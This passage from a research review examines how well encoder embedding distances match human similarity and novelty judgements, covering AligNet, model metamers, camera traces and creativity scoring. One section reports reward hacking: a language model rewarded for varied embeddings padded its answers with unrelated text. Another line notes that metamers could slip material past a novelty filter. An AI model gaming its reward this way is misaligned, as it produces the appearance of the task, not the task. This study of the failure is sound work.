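On coarse triplets, the original encoders matched people 35% to 57% of the time, while people agreed with each other 62% of the time. The largest classifier, ViT-L, scored barely above chance on these triplets but had the best score of any original encoder at class boundaries. Its training can explain both results, because a classifier has to keep 1,000 classes apart but its loss doesn't depend much on which classes end up as neighbours. It can label photographs of dogs, fish and bicycles correctly without placing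 the dogs closer to the fish than to the bicycles.

Muttenthaler and colleagues report that ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They generated 20 million odd-one-out answers from the embeddings of VGG-16, an older image classifier, and looked for a small number of dimensions that could reproduce them. They did the same with the human answers in THINGS, and found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two raters then looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, such as being food. Many more of the network's dimensions were visual, such as being round, green or stringy, or mixed the two.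 Four other networks showed the same tendency. A network that gives greenness a large weight can easily place a green lizard near leaves.

Wrong rankings would do less harm if they came with a warning, such as a near-tie between the similarities. Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for such a warning by comparing the encoders' uncertainty with people's response times. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the three similarities in a triplet, which is highest when all three are equal. People took longer on triplets they disagreed about, so response time is a reasonable guide to difficulty. But its correlation with the original encoders' uncertainty was only −0.01 to 0.18 on coarse triplets and 0.05 to 0.16 on fine-grained ones. It was higher at class boundaries, at 0.21 to 0.43. A large gap between two novelty scores is therefore poor evidence that people would find the ranking obvious.

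These results suggest that novelty scores are most likely to be wrong for items of a new kind. When a collection already contains items of the same kind, they are usually the new item's nearest neighbours, and most encoders are good at finding them. An item of a new kind has no such neighbours, so its score depends on distances between categories, where the original encoders did worst. Someone collecting pictures of plants might want to know when an animal turns up, but ViT-B could give a lizard a lower novelty score than an unusual cactus.

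Models are most likely to misrank differences between categories, followed closely by differences within a category. Averaged over the seven original encoders, accuracy was 17 percentage points below human agreement on coarse triplets, 14 points below on fine-grained ones, and 3 points below at class boundaries.

### How AligNet changes the distances

Lampinen and Greff explain that training encoders directly on the human answers in THINGS fails because the dataset has too few images. A large model soon overfits to them and loses much of what it had learned. AligNet instead uses the human answers to adjust one model, the teacher, which then labels a much larger set of images for training the others.

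The teacher is a large version of SigLIP. Muttenthaler and colleagues keep the model itself fixed and learn one linear adjustment of its embeddings:

x′ = Wx + b

Here x is the original embedding, W is a matrix that stretches and mixes its dimensions, and b is a constant shift. Training chooses W and b so that the adjusted similarities predict human answers, while a penalty keeps W close to a plain rescaling, which preserves most of the original neighbours. The training targets are probabilities from a statistical method that *VICE* (2022) introduced, so a triplet on which people would disagree isn't treated as having one right answer. This adjustment raises the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44% to 62%.

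The next step creates synthetic triplets. The researchers sort about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's adjusted embeddings. They then draw 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For images i, j and k with similarities s, the teacher's probability that i and j belong together is

p(i, j) = e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

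If the similarities were 2 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The teacher would most likely leave out the starfish.

In the last step, called distillation, other encoders learn to reproduce these probabilities. For each triplet, the loss is

loss = Σ p log(p / q), summed over the three pairs

where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The loss is 0 if they agree. If the student swapped the probabilities for fox and cat and for fox and starfish, it would be about 0.42. A second penalty discourages the student's weights from moving far from where they started.

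After alignment with AligNet, all seven encoders chose the majority answer on 66% to 69% of coarse triplets, more often than a typical person did. Accuracy on fine-grained triplets rose to between 59% and 63%, still below human agreement, though DINOv1 did not improve on them. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times rose to about 0.5. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested people on triplets where an aligned model and a comparison model gave different answers, and every participant agreed more often with the aligned model.

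Part of the improvement came from copying a better encoder. When the researchers distilled the teacher without first adjusting it to human data, ViT-L still rose from 35% to 58% on coarse triplets. But DINOv2 fell from 57% to 49%, and no encoder scored above 59%, so the human answers were necessary for the final result.

Some encoders hardly needed distillation. A linear adjustment alone to SigLIP's own embeddings raised its coarse accuracy from 47% to 68%, as high as after the full procedure. The embeddings already contained the information needed to group objects as people do, but weighted it wrongly. The same adjustment raised ViT-L's accuracy only from 35% to 42%. A developer who wants better distances between categories can therefore try a simple reweighting first, but whether it works depends on the encoder.

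The adjustment can also make some novelty scores worse. AligNet tends to move images of the same basic category closer together and images from very different categories further apart. A developer who keeps the old cut-off may find more new categories but miss new varieties within a category, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog in a collection of dogs. Fine-grained rankings improved for most encoders, so a lower cut-off for items within known categories could help detect some of these varieties.

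Muttenthaler and colleagues also used Levels to test two of Google's multimodal models, which take both images and text. They prompted each model to pick the one of three images that was least similar to the others. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched people on 55% of coarse, 59% of fine-grained and 89% of class-boundary triplets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61%, 61% and 90%. On coarse triplets, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than all the original encoders but worse than all the aligned ones. These scores come from prompted answers, so they measure how well the models would work as LLM judges rather than how well their embedding distances work.

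### Words and mixed pairs

Muttenthaler and colleagues expect similar problems in language models, which also learn mainly to separate close alternatives. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, compared text and multimodal embeddings with judgements from the public. On a website, 115 people each made 25 comparisons, choosing the more similar of two pairs of items. The items could be words, images or a mixture. The researchers then checked whether cosine similarity favoured the same pair, which would happen half the time by chance.

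Seven text encoders agreed with people on 57% to 69% of comparisons between pairs of words. Five multimodal encoders, which were also tested on images and mixed pairs, agreed on 52% to 57% overall. Their agreement was highest when every item was an image (about 59% to 64%) and lowest when every item was a word, with some below 50%. Li and colleagues suggest that fitting images and text into one space may leave less room for fine distinctions between words. If so, a multimodal encoder would be a risky choice for scoring the novelty of short texts.

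The benchmark is a less reliable measure of how badly the encoders do because people agreed so little with one another. On the 161 comparisons that exactly two people answered, the two agreed 85 times, or 53%. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The benchmark pairs words at random, so people probably often had to choose the slightly less unrelated of two unrelated pairs. People agreed more on the 75 comparisons with 11 or more answers, where the average disagreement was equivalent to a split of about 72 to 28. But Li and colleagues don't report a noise ceiling, the best score possible given how much people disagree, so 69% could be close to that limit or well below it.

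### Letting the comparison depend on context

AligNet gives an encoder better distances, but they are still fixed. Born and colleagues used Nosofsky's changing weights to build a model whose distances vary with context. In one of their examples, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed distances picks the dog as the odd one out, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. When people saw the same images next to a photograph of a deer, they picked the canoe, because the deer drew attention to the horse. The context-sensitive model also picked the canoe.

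It takes the embedding of the context image and calculates a matrix A from it. The similarity of images i and j is then

s(i, j) = xᵢᵀ A xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are their adjusted embeddings, scaled to length 1. If A left every dimension unchanged, this would be ordinary cosine similarity. For the deer, A increases the weight of directions that the dog and the horse share and reduces the weight of those that the two vehicles share.

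The context matrix also helped encoders that had already been trained with AligNet. They matched about 59% of human answers with an extra fixed adjustment for the new task, and 67% to 69% with the context matrix. So even distances trained on human judgements leave out something that people use.

Applying this to novelty scores would require a suitable context, which could be a picture of what the user is looking for or perhaps a summary of the reference set, though Born and colleagues tested only single images. To produce their training data, the original participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each choice into triplets by assuming that the two selected images were more like each other than like the rest. That assumption may not hold, because someone might pick one image for its colour and the other for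 its shape.

### Evidence that models and people share a structure

Other studies find more agreement. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out answers about the THINGS objects from language models and multimodal models. They found 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, that predicted the answers. The objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgements, and the dimensions corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. According to the news agency Xinhua (2025), the multimodal models matched human choices more consistently than the language models did. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts share fundamental features with human ones but are not identical to them.

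Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, found close agreement between models and people on more unusual material. They asked several vision-language models to rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks, or 64,620 pairs. They built an eight-dimensional map from each model's ratings, then rotated and rescaled it to fit a map based on human judgements. For GPT-4o, the correlation between the two maps was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size. The GPT-4o and Llama 4 maps were also better than the map from human similarity ratings at predicting how people learning to classify rocks would sort them. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings may contain less noise, since most pairs had only one or two human ratings.

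Plain embedding distances also recovered several of these dimensions but did poorly on hue. The correlation for red versus green was 0.09 for a CLIP encoder and 0.01 for an image classifier, compared with 0.75 for the ratings of the best vision-language model. If a geologist's collection held only greenish rocks, a novelty score based on those distances could easily be low for the first red one.

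Rescaling the maps also matters. Sanders and colleagues point out that people and models may use the same dimensions but weight them differently, so the original distances could still rank pairs differently than people do. Evidence of shared dimensions helps anyone who can estimate new weights, but it doesn't show that the original distances can be used unchanged.

Training on language seems to help encoders match human similarity judgments at the level of individual objects. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tried to match each object in a human similarity map to the same object in an encoder's map, using only the distances between objects and not their names. With CLIP encoders, they matched up to 20% of the 1,854 objects correctly, compared with about one in 1,854 by chance. Encoders trained on images alone did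 no better than chance on individual objects but captured some of the broad categories. In Levels, however, the DINO encoders, which were trained on images alone, were the best of the original models on both coarse and fine-grained triplets. The ranking of encoders by similarity to humans therefore depends partly on the models included and on the test.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave 77 openly available language models a similar task with the names of 128 THINGS objects. Training to follow instructions was among the strongest predictors of agreement with people, while the number of parameters had little influence. Like Du and colleagues, they used the models' answers to prompts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) instead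 used representations taken from language models, which also predicted human choices in THINGS but did not reach the noise ceiling.

Some kinds of difference may be hard to learn from text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, studied about 4,442 word concepts and found that language models did worse on features connected with the senses and movement than on other features. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and linked the improvement to GPT-4's training on images. A score based only on text may therefore underestimate novelty, for example in a recipe with an unusual texture.

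A broader claim is that separately trained models are converging on the same structure. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence from text, images, sound and brain recordings. In one study they describe, Schnaus and colleagues matched image embeddings to word embeddings using only the distances within each space, with no paired examples. They classified 51% of images correctly on a ten-class test, where guessing would give 10%. Ramidi and Scharp accept that the structure is shared but reject the view that it must reflect some fundamental level of reality. It might instead come from the training algorithms, the way human brains process information, or the fact that all the data come from human life on Earth.

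Even if models converge, they could share the same errors. Two encoders trained on similar web pages may both place lizards near leaves, so their agreement does not independently confirm that a lizard is a minor variation on a plant. Convergence is also far from complete. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that their original encoders organised images quite differently from one another and became much more alike only after training with AligNet.

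### When fitting creates the agreement

Many claims that encoders resemble people rest on scores measured after researchers have adjusted the embeddings to fit human choices. Avitan and Golan tested what such scores show about the original encoder. They fitted a full linear adjustment to each of 20 vision models, using 4.5 million human answers from THINGS. Several models then came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. The models' maps of the 1,854 objects had all moved towards the same human-like arrangement, including those that started far from it.

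The researchers then ran simulations in which they knew which model was correct. They used one adjusted model to generate artificial human answers that disagreed with each other as much as real people's do. They then fitted all 20 original models to these answers and checked which predicted new ones best. If predictive accuracy identifies the right model, the best predictor should be the model that generated the data.

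With a few thousand triplets, the model that had generated the answers ranked first less than 20% of the time. With 100,000 it ranked first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. The errors were systematic, with one CLIP model often ranking first when another model had generated the answers. Giving all the models the same number of adjustable values did not solve the problem. Less flexible adjustments made the models easier to tell apart but predicted real human answers less well.

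A high score after fitting therefore shows that an encoder's embeddings contain enough information to predict human choices. It doesn't show that the encoder grouped objects as people do before fitting, or that it did so more closely than an encoder with a slightly lower score. The scores for the original encoders in Levels don't have this problem because they involve no fitting. The scores after AligNet show that training on human judgements can carry over to new photographs and new participants, but they aren't evidence that vision models come to organise objects as people do without such training.

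An adjusted distance that predicts users' judgements can be useful for a novelty score whether or not its encoder is the best theory of human vision. But Avitan and Golan tested their models on new images from the same collection, and a novelty detector has to handle items unlike those used for fitting. They recommend testing models on unfamiliar kinds of image and on cases where the models disagree. For the second test, a developer could ask people about the items that two adjusted encoders rank most differently.

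### Average judgements of ordinary objects

The evidence in this section comes mostly from pooled answers. If four people out of ten disagree with the majority on a coarse triplet, some may have answered carelessly, while others may consistently group things differently. With only one answer per triplet in most of THINGS and five in Levels, researchers can't easily tell carelessness from consistent disagreement. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may vary systematically between individuals and cultures. The participants in Levels were 18 to 50 years old, fluent in English and recruited online. An encoder that predicts their majority answer could still be wrong for a specialist who sees distinctions most of them would miss.

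The choice of objects may also limit how far the improvements extend. On an older set of similarity ratings within single categories, AligNet clearly improved the results for animals and cars, but the researchers saw little difference between their methods for fruits, furniture and vegetables. They suspect this is because THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and cars. Apart from the rocks, most of the images show common objects with everyday names. No similar collection of human judgements exists for the items that an agent exploring a building or a tester reading attack prompts has to compare.

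Finally, the participants judged similarity, not novelty. They saw a few items at once and had no collection to remember, so their answers can't show how a person's sense of what is new changes after they have seen ten lizards.

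## Inputs that a model treats as the same and people do not

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and ResNet50, a widely used image network, reduces them to an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Many different images must therefore have almost the same embedding. This is harmless if the network discards only what people also ignore, such as a small shift in position. Odd-one-out experiments can't fully test this, because they use only the photographs that researchers chose. A more direct test is to construct an input that the network represents in the same way as a given photograph, then ask people what they see. Researchers call such an input a model metamer, after the colour-science term for lights that differ physically but look identical.

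### How to make a metamer

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, set out the method for both images and sounds. A network processes an image in stages, and each stage calculates a set of numbers, its activations, from those of the stage before. To make a metamer of a photograph of a dog, the researchers first record the activations A that the photograph produces at a chosen stage. They then feed in random noise, record its activations A′, and calculate the mismatch:

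mismatch = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The mismatch is 0 when the two sets of activations are identical. The researchers calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the mismatch, adjust all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeat this 24,000 times. The network stays fixed, and no step is designed to make the picture look more or less like a dog. Every later stage of the network depends only on the matched one, so the activations there match too.

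The match is never exact, so Feather and colleagues applied two checks. The metamer's activations had to match the original's much more closely than those of randomly chosen pairs match each other, and the network had to give both images the same label. A metamer that passes both checks has nearly the same embedding as the dog photograph. If the photograph is in the reference set, the metamer's nearest-neighbour distance is close to 0. This is missed novelty if people see something else entirely in the metamer.

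People can often tell a metamer from its original by fine details that it is reasonable for a network to discard. Feather and colleagues therefore used a more lenient test and asked whether people could still recognise the object or word.

### What people recognise

The image experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and knife. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people recognised about 89% of the natural photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

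Metamers from the early stages of a network closely resembled the originals. Participants recognized fewer metamers from each successive stage, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last stages of all ten standard vision networks. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. The participants' wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so people weren't consistently seeing some other object.

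In the sound experiment, participants heard a two-second clip of speech and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. Recognition again fell sharply at the late stages of both networks tested.

Four networks that learned from unlabelled images, mostly by matching crops of the same photograph, gave similar results, so labels were not the cause. Networks' known tendency to rely on texture did not explain the failure either, since training on images with altered textures brought no improvement.

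Adversarial training made late-stage metamers significantly easier for people to recognise. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for people to see, that makes a network give the wrong label. Adversarial training adds images changed in this way to the training data, with their correct labels. Training with random changes of the same size did not make the metamers significantly easier to recognise. People still recognised the metamers from adversarially trained networks less often than natural images. Networks that better resisted adversarial perturbations did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A developer therefore can't assume that an encoder that resists adversarial perturbations will also avoid this kind of missed novelty.

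### Blind spots peculiar to one model

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50, and the metamers that other networks had trouble recognising were largely the ones that people had trouble with too. Much of what a network discards therefore seems to be peculiar to that network, rather than something it must discard to recognise objects. Adversarial training appears to work by removing some of these peculiarities.

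Individual people might also have blind spots, but nobody can test for them with the same method because it needs access to every activation. But changes in training and design reduced the networks' peculiarities, so a system can recognise objects with fewer of them.

Because these blind spots differ between networks, asking people about items that two encoders score very differently could catch some of the missed novelty.

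Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made metamers for three or four networks at once. Their program adjusts the picture for ten steps to match the first network's activations, then for ten steps to match the second's, and keeps rotating through the networks for 40,000 steps in total. A picture that matches all of the networks' activations depends less on the peculiarities of any one network.

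They measured success by how often about 25 other networks labelled the metamer correctly. Late-stage metamers scored 42% on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches, produced recognisable metamers, but groups of transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start, did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks still often mislabelled.

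Lukas and colleagues used no human raters. They relied on the earlier finding that other networks and people tend to fail on the same metamers, but that finding came from metamers made for single networks. Similar networks may recognize a picture fitted to four networks more easily than people do, so 42% could overstate how often people would recognize such pictures. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also extends the method, to networks that process graphs.

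### Letting people steer the search

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) reversed the procedure by starting from a photograph and changing it along a direction in a network's feature space until people noticed. In each trial, a participant saw the original and the changed image in random order, then saw one of them again and said which it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and a mistake made it larger. The threshold was the size of change at which people answered correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

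Eight participants looked at a central point while the images appeared off to the side for 0.2 seconds. The network was an adversarially trained ResNet50. The features were summaries of texture, scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation across natural photographs.

| Stage of the network | Threshold at 4° from the centre of gaze | Threshold at 12° |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50.7 | 70.8 |
| Middle | 0.51 | 0.72 |
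| Late | 0.17 | 0.19 |

An image could move about 50 standard deviations along an early feature before people reliably noticed. A novelty score based on those features could therefore be very high for a picture that looks unchanged, a case of false novelty. Kamao and colleagues warn that the units are not fully comparable between stages, but people were also least sensitive to changes in the early features under four other measures of image difference.

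Embeddings usually come from a network's late stages, where people noticed much smaller movements. This is reassuring about false novelty, but only for the few directions tested in one network. Researchers chose that network because earlier work had found it unusually close to human vision.

### Changes that people cannot see

Other networks can be much less stable. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) adjusts one image until its embedding matches another image's. Some of the resulting images look identical to people but have very different embeddings. Others show canoes, balloons and a ladybird but have nearly the same embedding, and the network labels them all as sunglasses. Embedding distance would make the first group look new to a collection that already holds the originals (false novelty) and the canoes look familiar to a collection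 of sunglasses (missed novelty).

Differences that people can't see can affect an encoder's embeddings even when nobody is attacking it. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders for traces of how an image was taken and stored. Using only the embeddings, a simple classifier could often predict how strongly a file had been compressed, and could predict the make of camera more accurately than chance.

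To test whether these traces affect distances, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner by nearest neighbour. Some encoders were almost always right when all the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the partner, but accuracy could drop below 85% when they came from the same type as the first photograph. In these errors, the encoder placed a different scene from a similar camera closer than the same scene from another camera. If someone photographs the same garden again with a new phone, the pictures could therefore score as more novel than old-camera pictures of a garden not in the collection.

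Encoders that learn to match images with captions, such as CLIP, were the most sensitive to these traces, and encoders that learn from images alone were the least sensitive. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this was because image-only training usually involves heavily cropping, recolouring and blurring the pictures. They trained a caption-matching model with and without such alterations, and found that the alterations weakened the traces.

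### Are such inputs too rare to matter?

Noise-like metamers hardly ever appear in photo collections. Feather and colleagues note that networks often resemble people on natural images and sounds, and behave strangely mainly on inputs far from their training data. On this view, metamers reveal a good deal about how networks work but add little to the error rate of a novelty score on ordinary material.

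The camera traces support part of this objection. When Ramos and colleagues gave every image a random amount of compression or sharpening, nearest-neighbour classification became only slightly less accurate. Accuracy fell much more when images of other kinds shared the new image's processing and images of its own kind did not. This pattern could still arise by accident, for instance if each hospital in a medical collection has its own scanner and mix of patients.

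Missed novelty also occurs among natural photographs. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large collections for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. It used 150 of these pairs to test simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly. The images differed in direction, number, viewpoint and whether a particular feature was present, and any of these differences could matter to someone checking a collection for new cases.

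Bigger CLIP-type models helped with only two of the nine kinds of difference, colour and the state of an object. *un²CLIP* (2025) later improved performance on such pairs through further training. But a search picked these pairs because CLIP failed on them, so they show that such cases exist, not how common they are. The same limit applies to the image pairs in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), which have an average CLIP similarity of 0.95 but differ in a detail that changes the answer to a question. People could also reliably see the difference in those pairs.

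### When a search earns reward for distance

Even if misjudged inputs are rare in a fixed collection, a program that seeks high novelty scores, such as an agent with a novelty bonus, can produce more of them. This applies mainly to false novelty, because metamers have low novelty scores and a search for distance would avoid them. Someone would look for metamers only if they wanted low scores, for example to get new material past a filter that blocks anything unfamiliar.

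A language model rewarded for varied embeddings can learn to produce false novelty. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers and for groups of responses whose embeddings spread out in many directions. The model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text. After working out how many coins a girl had, for example, it went on to a question about the last digits of powers of 5. The extra text made the embeddings more varied without offering another way to solve the problem.

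Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the problem. The model then added text that was only superficially related, such as a problem about walking Bobby's dog after one about his lunch breaks. This padding disappeared when a separate reward model scored the whole response for quality. In a small check on 18 prompts from several tasks, people then rated the diversity-trained model's responses as at least as varied as an ordinary model's every time. Training a model to raise an embedding score can therefore produce variety that people recognise, provided something else penalises the shortcuts.

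*DivRL* (2026) encountered a similar problem when training an image generator to show the same subject in varied ways. At first it used only a diversity reward, and some outputs lost the subject altogether because random, inconsistent images also raised the reward. It fixed this by adding a second measure that cuts the reward when the subject is no longer recognisably the same. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does something similar for text, giving credit for distance only to responses above a quality threshold.

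Anyone who reads the text or looks at the picture can see all these shortcuts. None of the studies reports that a reward for distance led a model to make the invisible changes that researchers can make on purpose, and such a reward does not favor invisible changes over visible ones.

The type of search also matters. Some image generators turn random noise into a picture, and a program can adjust that noise to move the picture's embedding away from earlier ones. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-grained changes to the noise are more likely to cause visible flaws. Its method therefore allows only broad changes that keep the overall strength of the noise constant, and produces more varied pictures of comparable quality. But *It's Never Too Late* (2026) found that when a program optimised the noise for distance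 between DINO embeddings, most of the change was broad anyway. This may be because the generator turns most starting noise into a plausible picture, a constraint that is absent when a program edits pixels directly.

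## Distance scores against human ratings of novelty

The odd-one-out experiments asked people about similarity. Creativity researchers have asked about novelty more directly, by having people rate the originality of tens of thousands of individual ideas. They have also scored some of these ideas with embedding distances, so their data show how well a distance predicts people's ratings of an individual idea.

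### Unusual uses for common objects

Most of this research uses the Alternate Uses Task, in which a person has a few minutes to name as many unusual uses as possible for a common object, such as a brick or a fork. Trained raters then score each answer, usually from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (highly creative). In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) write that raters are usually told to consider how uncommon an answer is among all the answers, how remote it is from what people commonly think of, and how clever it is.

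Semantic distance is a cheap automatic alternative. It is the cosine distance between the embedding of the object and the embedding of the answer.

Suppose someone suggests using a shovel to "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The vectors for the shovel and the suggested use are 68 degrees apart. The cosine of 68 degrees is 0.37, so the answer scores 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. For comparison, "coffee" has a distance of 0.46 from "drink" and 0.93 from "write".

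Semantic distance scores novelty against a reference set that contains only the object. It is based on the idea that creative people connect remote concepts. But it ignores everyone else's answers, so if a hundred people suggested flinging tennis balls in the same words, each would score 0.63. An unrelated word such as "parliament" could score higher, although it isn't a use for a shovel.

Long answers create another problem. Older models assign a vector to each word, so a scorer has to combine the words of an answer, often by adding their vectors. Suppose "fork" is at (1, 0) and "bridge" is at (0, 1), which gives a cosine distance of 1. If someone says "metal bridge" and "metal" is at (0.8, 0.6), the sum is (0.8, 1.6) and the distance falls to 0.55. The score drops because metal is related to forks, although the idea is hardly less original. *A mad method to assess idea novelty* proposes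 maximum associative distance, which uses only the most remote word in the answer and would leave this example at 1. The paper found that this method handles answers of several words much as human raters do.

### Scorers trained on human ratings

Domanti and colleagues cite a correlation with human ratings of 0.20 for semantic distance and up to 0.813 for a system called OCSAI. Squaring these correlations shows that semantic distance accounts for 4% of the variation in ratings and OCSAI for up to 66%. One of the two papers they cite for this contrast is the 2023 paper by Organisciak, Acar, Dumas and Berthiaume that introduced OCSAI, according to OpenScoring's *The Research Behind OCSAI*. OpenScoring's website still offers distance scoring and calls it well validated, but its *Semantic Scoring* recommends OCSAI for most purposes because it agrees better with human ratings.

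OCSAI predicts a rating from the object and the answer instead of measuring distance. It has no reference set and need not give remote answers higher scores. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model, on 27,217 human-rated answers from nine datasets. CLAUS, a similar scorer, was trained on 136,621 rated answers in 12 languages. The correlation of 0.81 is therefore evidence that a model can learn to predict originality ratings from text. It does not support embedding distances, which are not fitted to human ratings.

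### Why results look better per person than per answer

According to Domanti and colleagues, semantic distance correlates only modestly with human ratings of single answers, but more strongly when researchers compare scores for each participant. Averaging over each participant's answers can produce this difference by itself.

Suppose a fifth of the variation in human ratings comes from differences between people, because some have better ideas on average, and the rest comes from differences between each person's own ideas. Suppose the same is true of the distance scores. The distance captures the differences between people perfectly, but it is pure chance which of a person's ideas it puts first. Across single answers, the correlation is then 0.2. If each person gives 15 answers and a researcher averages them, most of the chance variation cancels out, and the correlation between the averages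 is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/15) ≈ 0.79

This score could be good enough for a psychologist looking for the most creative people, but using it to pick the most original of one person's 15 ideas would do no better than drawing lots. Systems that filter images, prompts or test questions have to choose single items, so the lower correlation applies to them, and selecting only the top scores makes the remaining error worse.

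### Longer answers and AI-written answers

Domanti and colleagues tested whether trained scorers treat answers from people and language models alike. In an earlier experiment, 81 psychology students had spent three minutes each listing uses for a shoe and a fork, and ChatGPT-4o had done the same tasks in 81 separate chats. The students gave 1,265 valid answers and ChatGPT-4o gave 3,548. Two trained raters had scored all 4,813 without knowing who wrote them. Domanti and colleagues added scores from OCSAI, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o, which was given the same instructions as the human raters.

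They then shortened each answer to its core idea and ran the automatic scorers again. For example, a description of a shoe filled with sand, pebbles and a tiny toothpick rake became "Portable Zen Garden". The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 5, with arrows from the full answers to the core ideas. For each scorer, the researchers split the students into lower- and higher-scoring halves.

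| Scorer | ChatGPT-4o's answers | Lower-scoring students | Higher-scoring students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| OCSAI | 2.87 → 2.77 | 2.62 → 2.46 | 2.70 → 2.80 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 → 3.02 | 2.96 → 2.95 | 3.09 → 3.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o as judge | 3.49 → 2.06 | 2.37 → 2.04 | 3.07 → 2.78 |

All three automatic scorers ranked ChatGPT-4o first on the full answers, while the human raters placed it between the two groups of students. On the core ideas, all three scorers ranked the higher-scoring students first, although OCSAI's margin narrowly missed statistical significance. Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference for AI-written answers disappeared once they controlled for elaboration, the amount of detail in an answer.

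This conclusion depends partly on comparing ChatGPT-4o with the better half of the students. If the two halves wrote equally many answers, OCSAI's average score for all the students' core ideas would be about 2.63, still below ChatGPT-4o's 2.77. Shortening the answers would then have removed only about a third of ChatGPT-4o's lead in OCSAI scores. CLAUS would rate the two sources almost equally, and the ChatGPT-4o judge would score the students clearly higher. An earlier study by Arora and colleagues also found that OCSAI scored AI-written answers above human ones after shortening.

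Elaboration might influence people too, but the human raters never scored the core ideas. Also, 94% of their ratings were exactly 2, so the order of the three groups depends on relatively few answers. This lack of variation may help explain why OCSAI's correlation with the human ratings was 0.59 for the students' answers, well below 0.81. The correlation was 0.28 for all the answers together, so a scorer trained on people's answers may be much less reliable on a language model's.

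Extra detail raised the trained scorers' ratings of ChatGPT-4o's answers, but it can lower a distance score computed by adding up word vectors.

### Comparing an answer with other answers

Scores that compare an answer with a collection of other answers are closer to the novelty scores that most AI systems use. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) calculated such a score for people's answers by comparing them with sets of 120 AI responses to the same task. The score combines two embedding-based measures: how isolated an answer is from dense clusters of ideas, and how poorly it fits into any one cluster.

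The score had almost no relation to human ratings of originality for uses of a brick and a knife. The standardised slope, which is interpreted much like a correlation, was 0.03, with a plausible range of −0.06 to 0.13. A second task was to advise Becky, a student whose roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work. The slope for this task was 0.20 for originality and 0.02 for solution quality.

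The reference set seems to matter. In the main analysis, Moon and colleagues compared people's answers with those of one model, GPT-5-mini. When they compared the brick answers with those of 66 language models instead, the slope for human-rated originality was 0.17. Raters probably compare an answer with what they expect other people to say, and one model's answers may represent that poorly.

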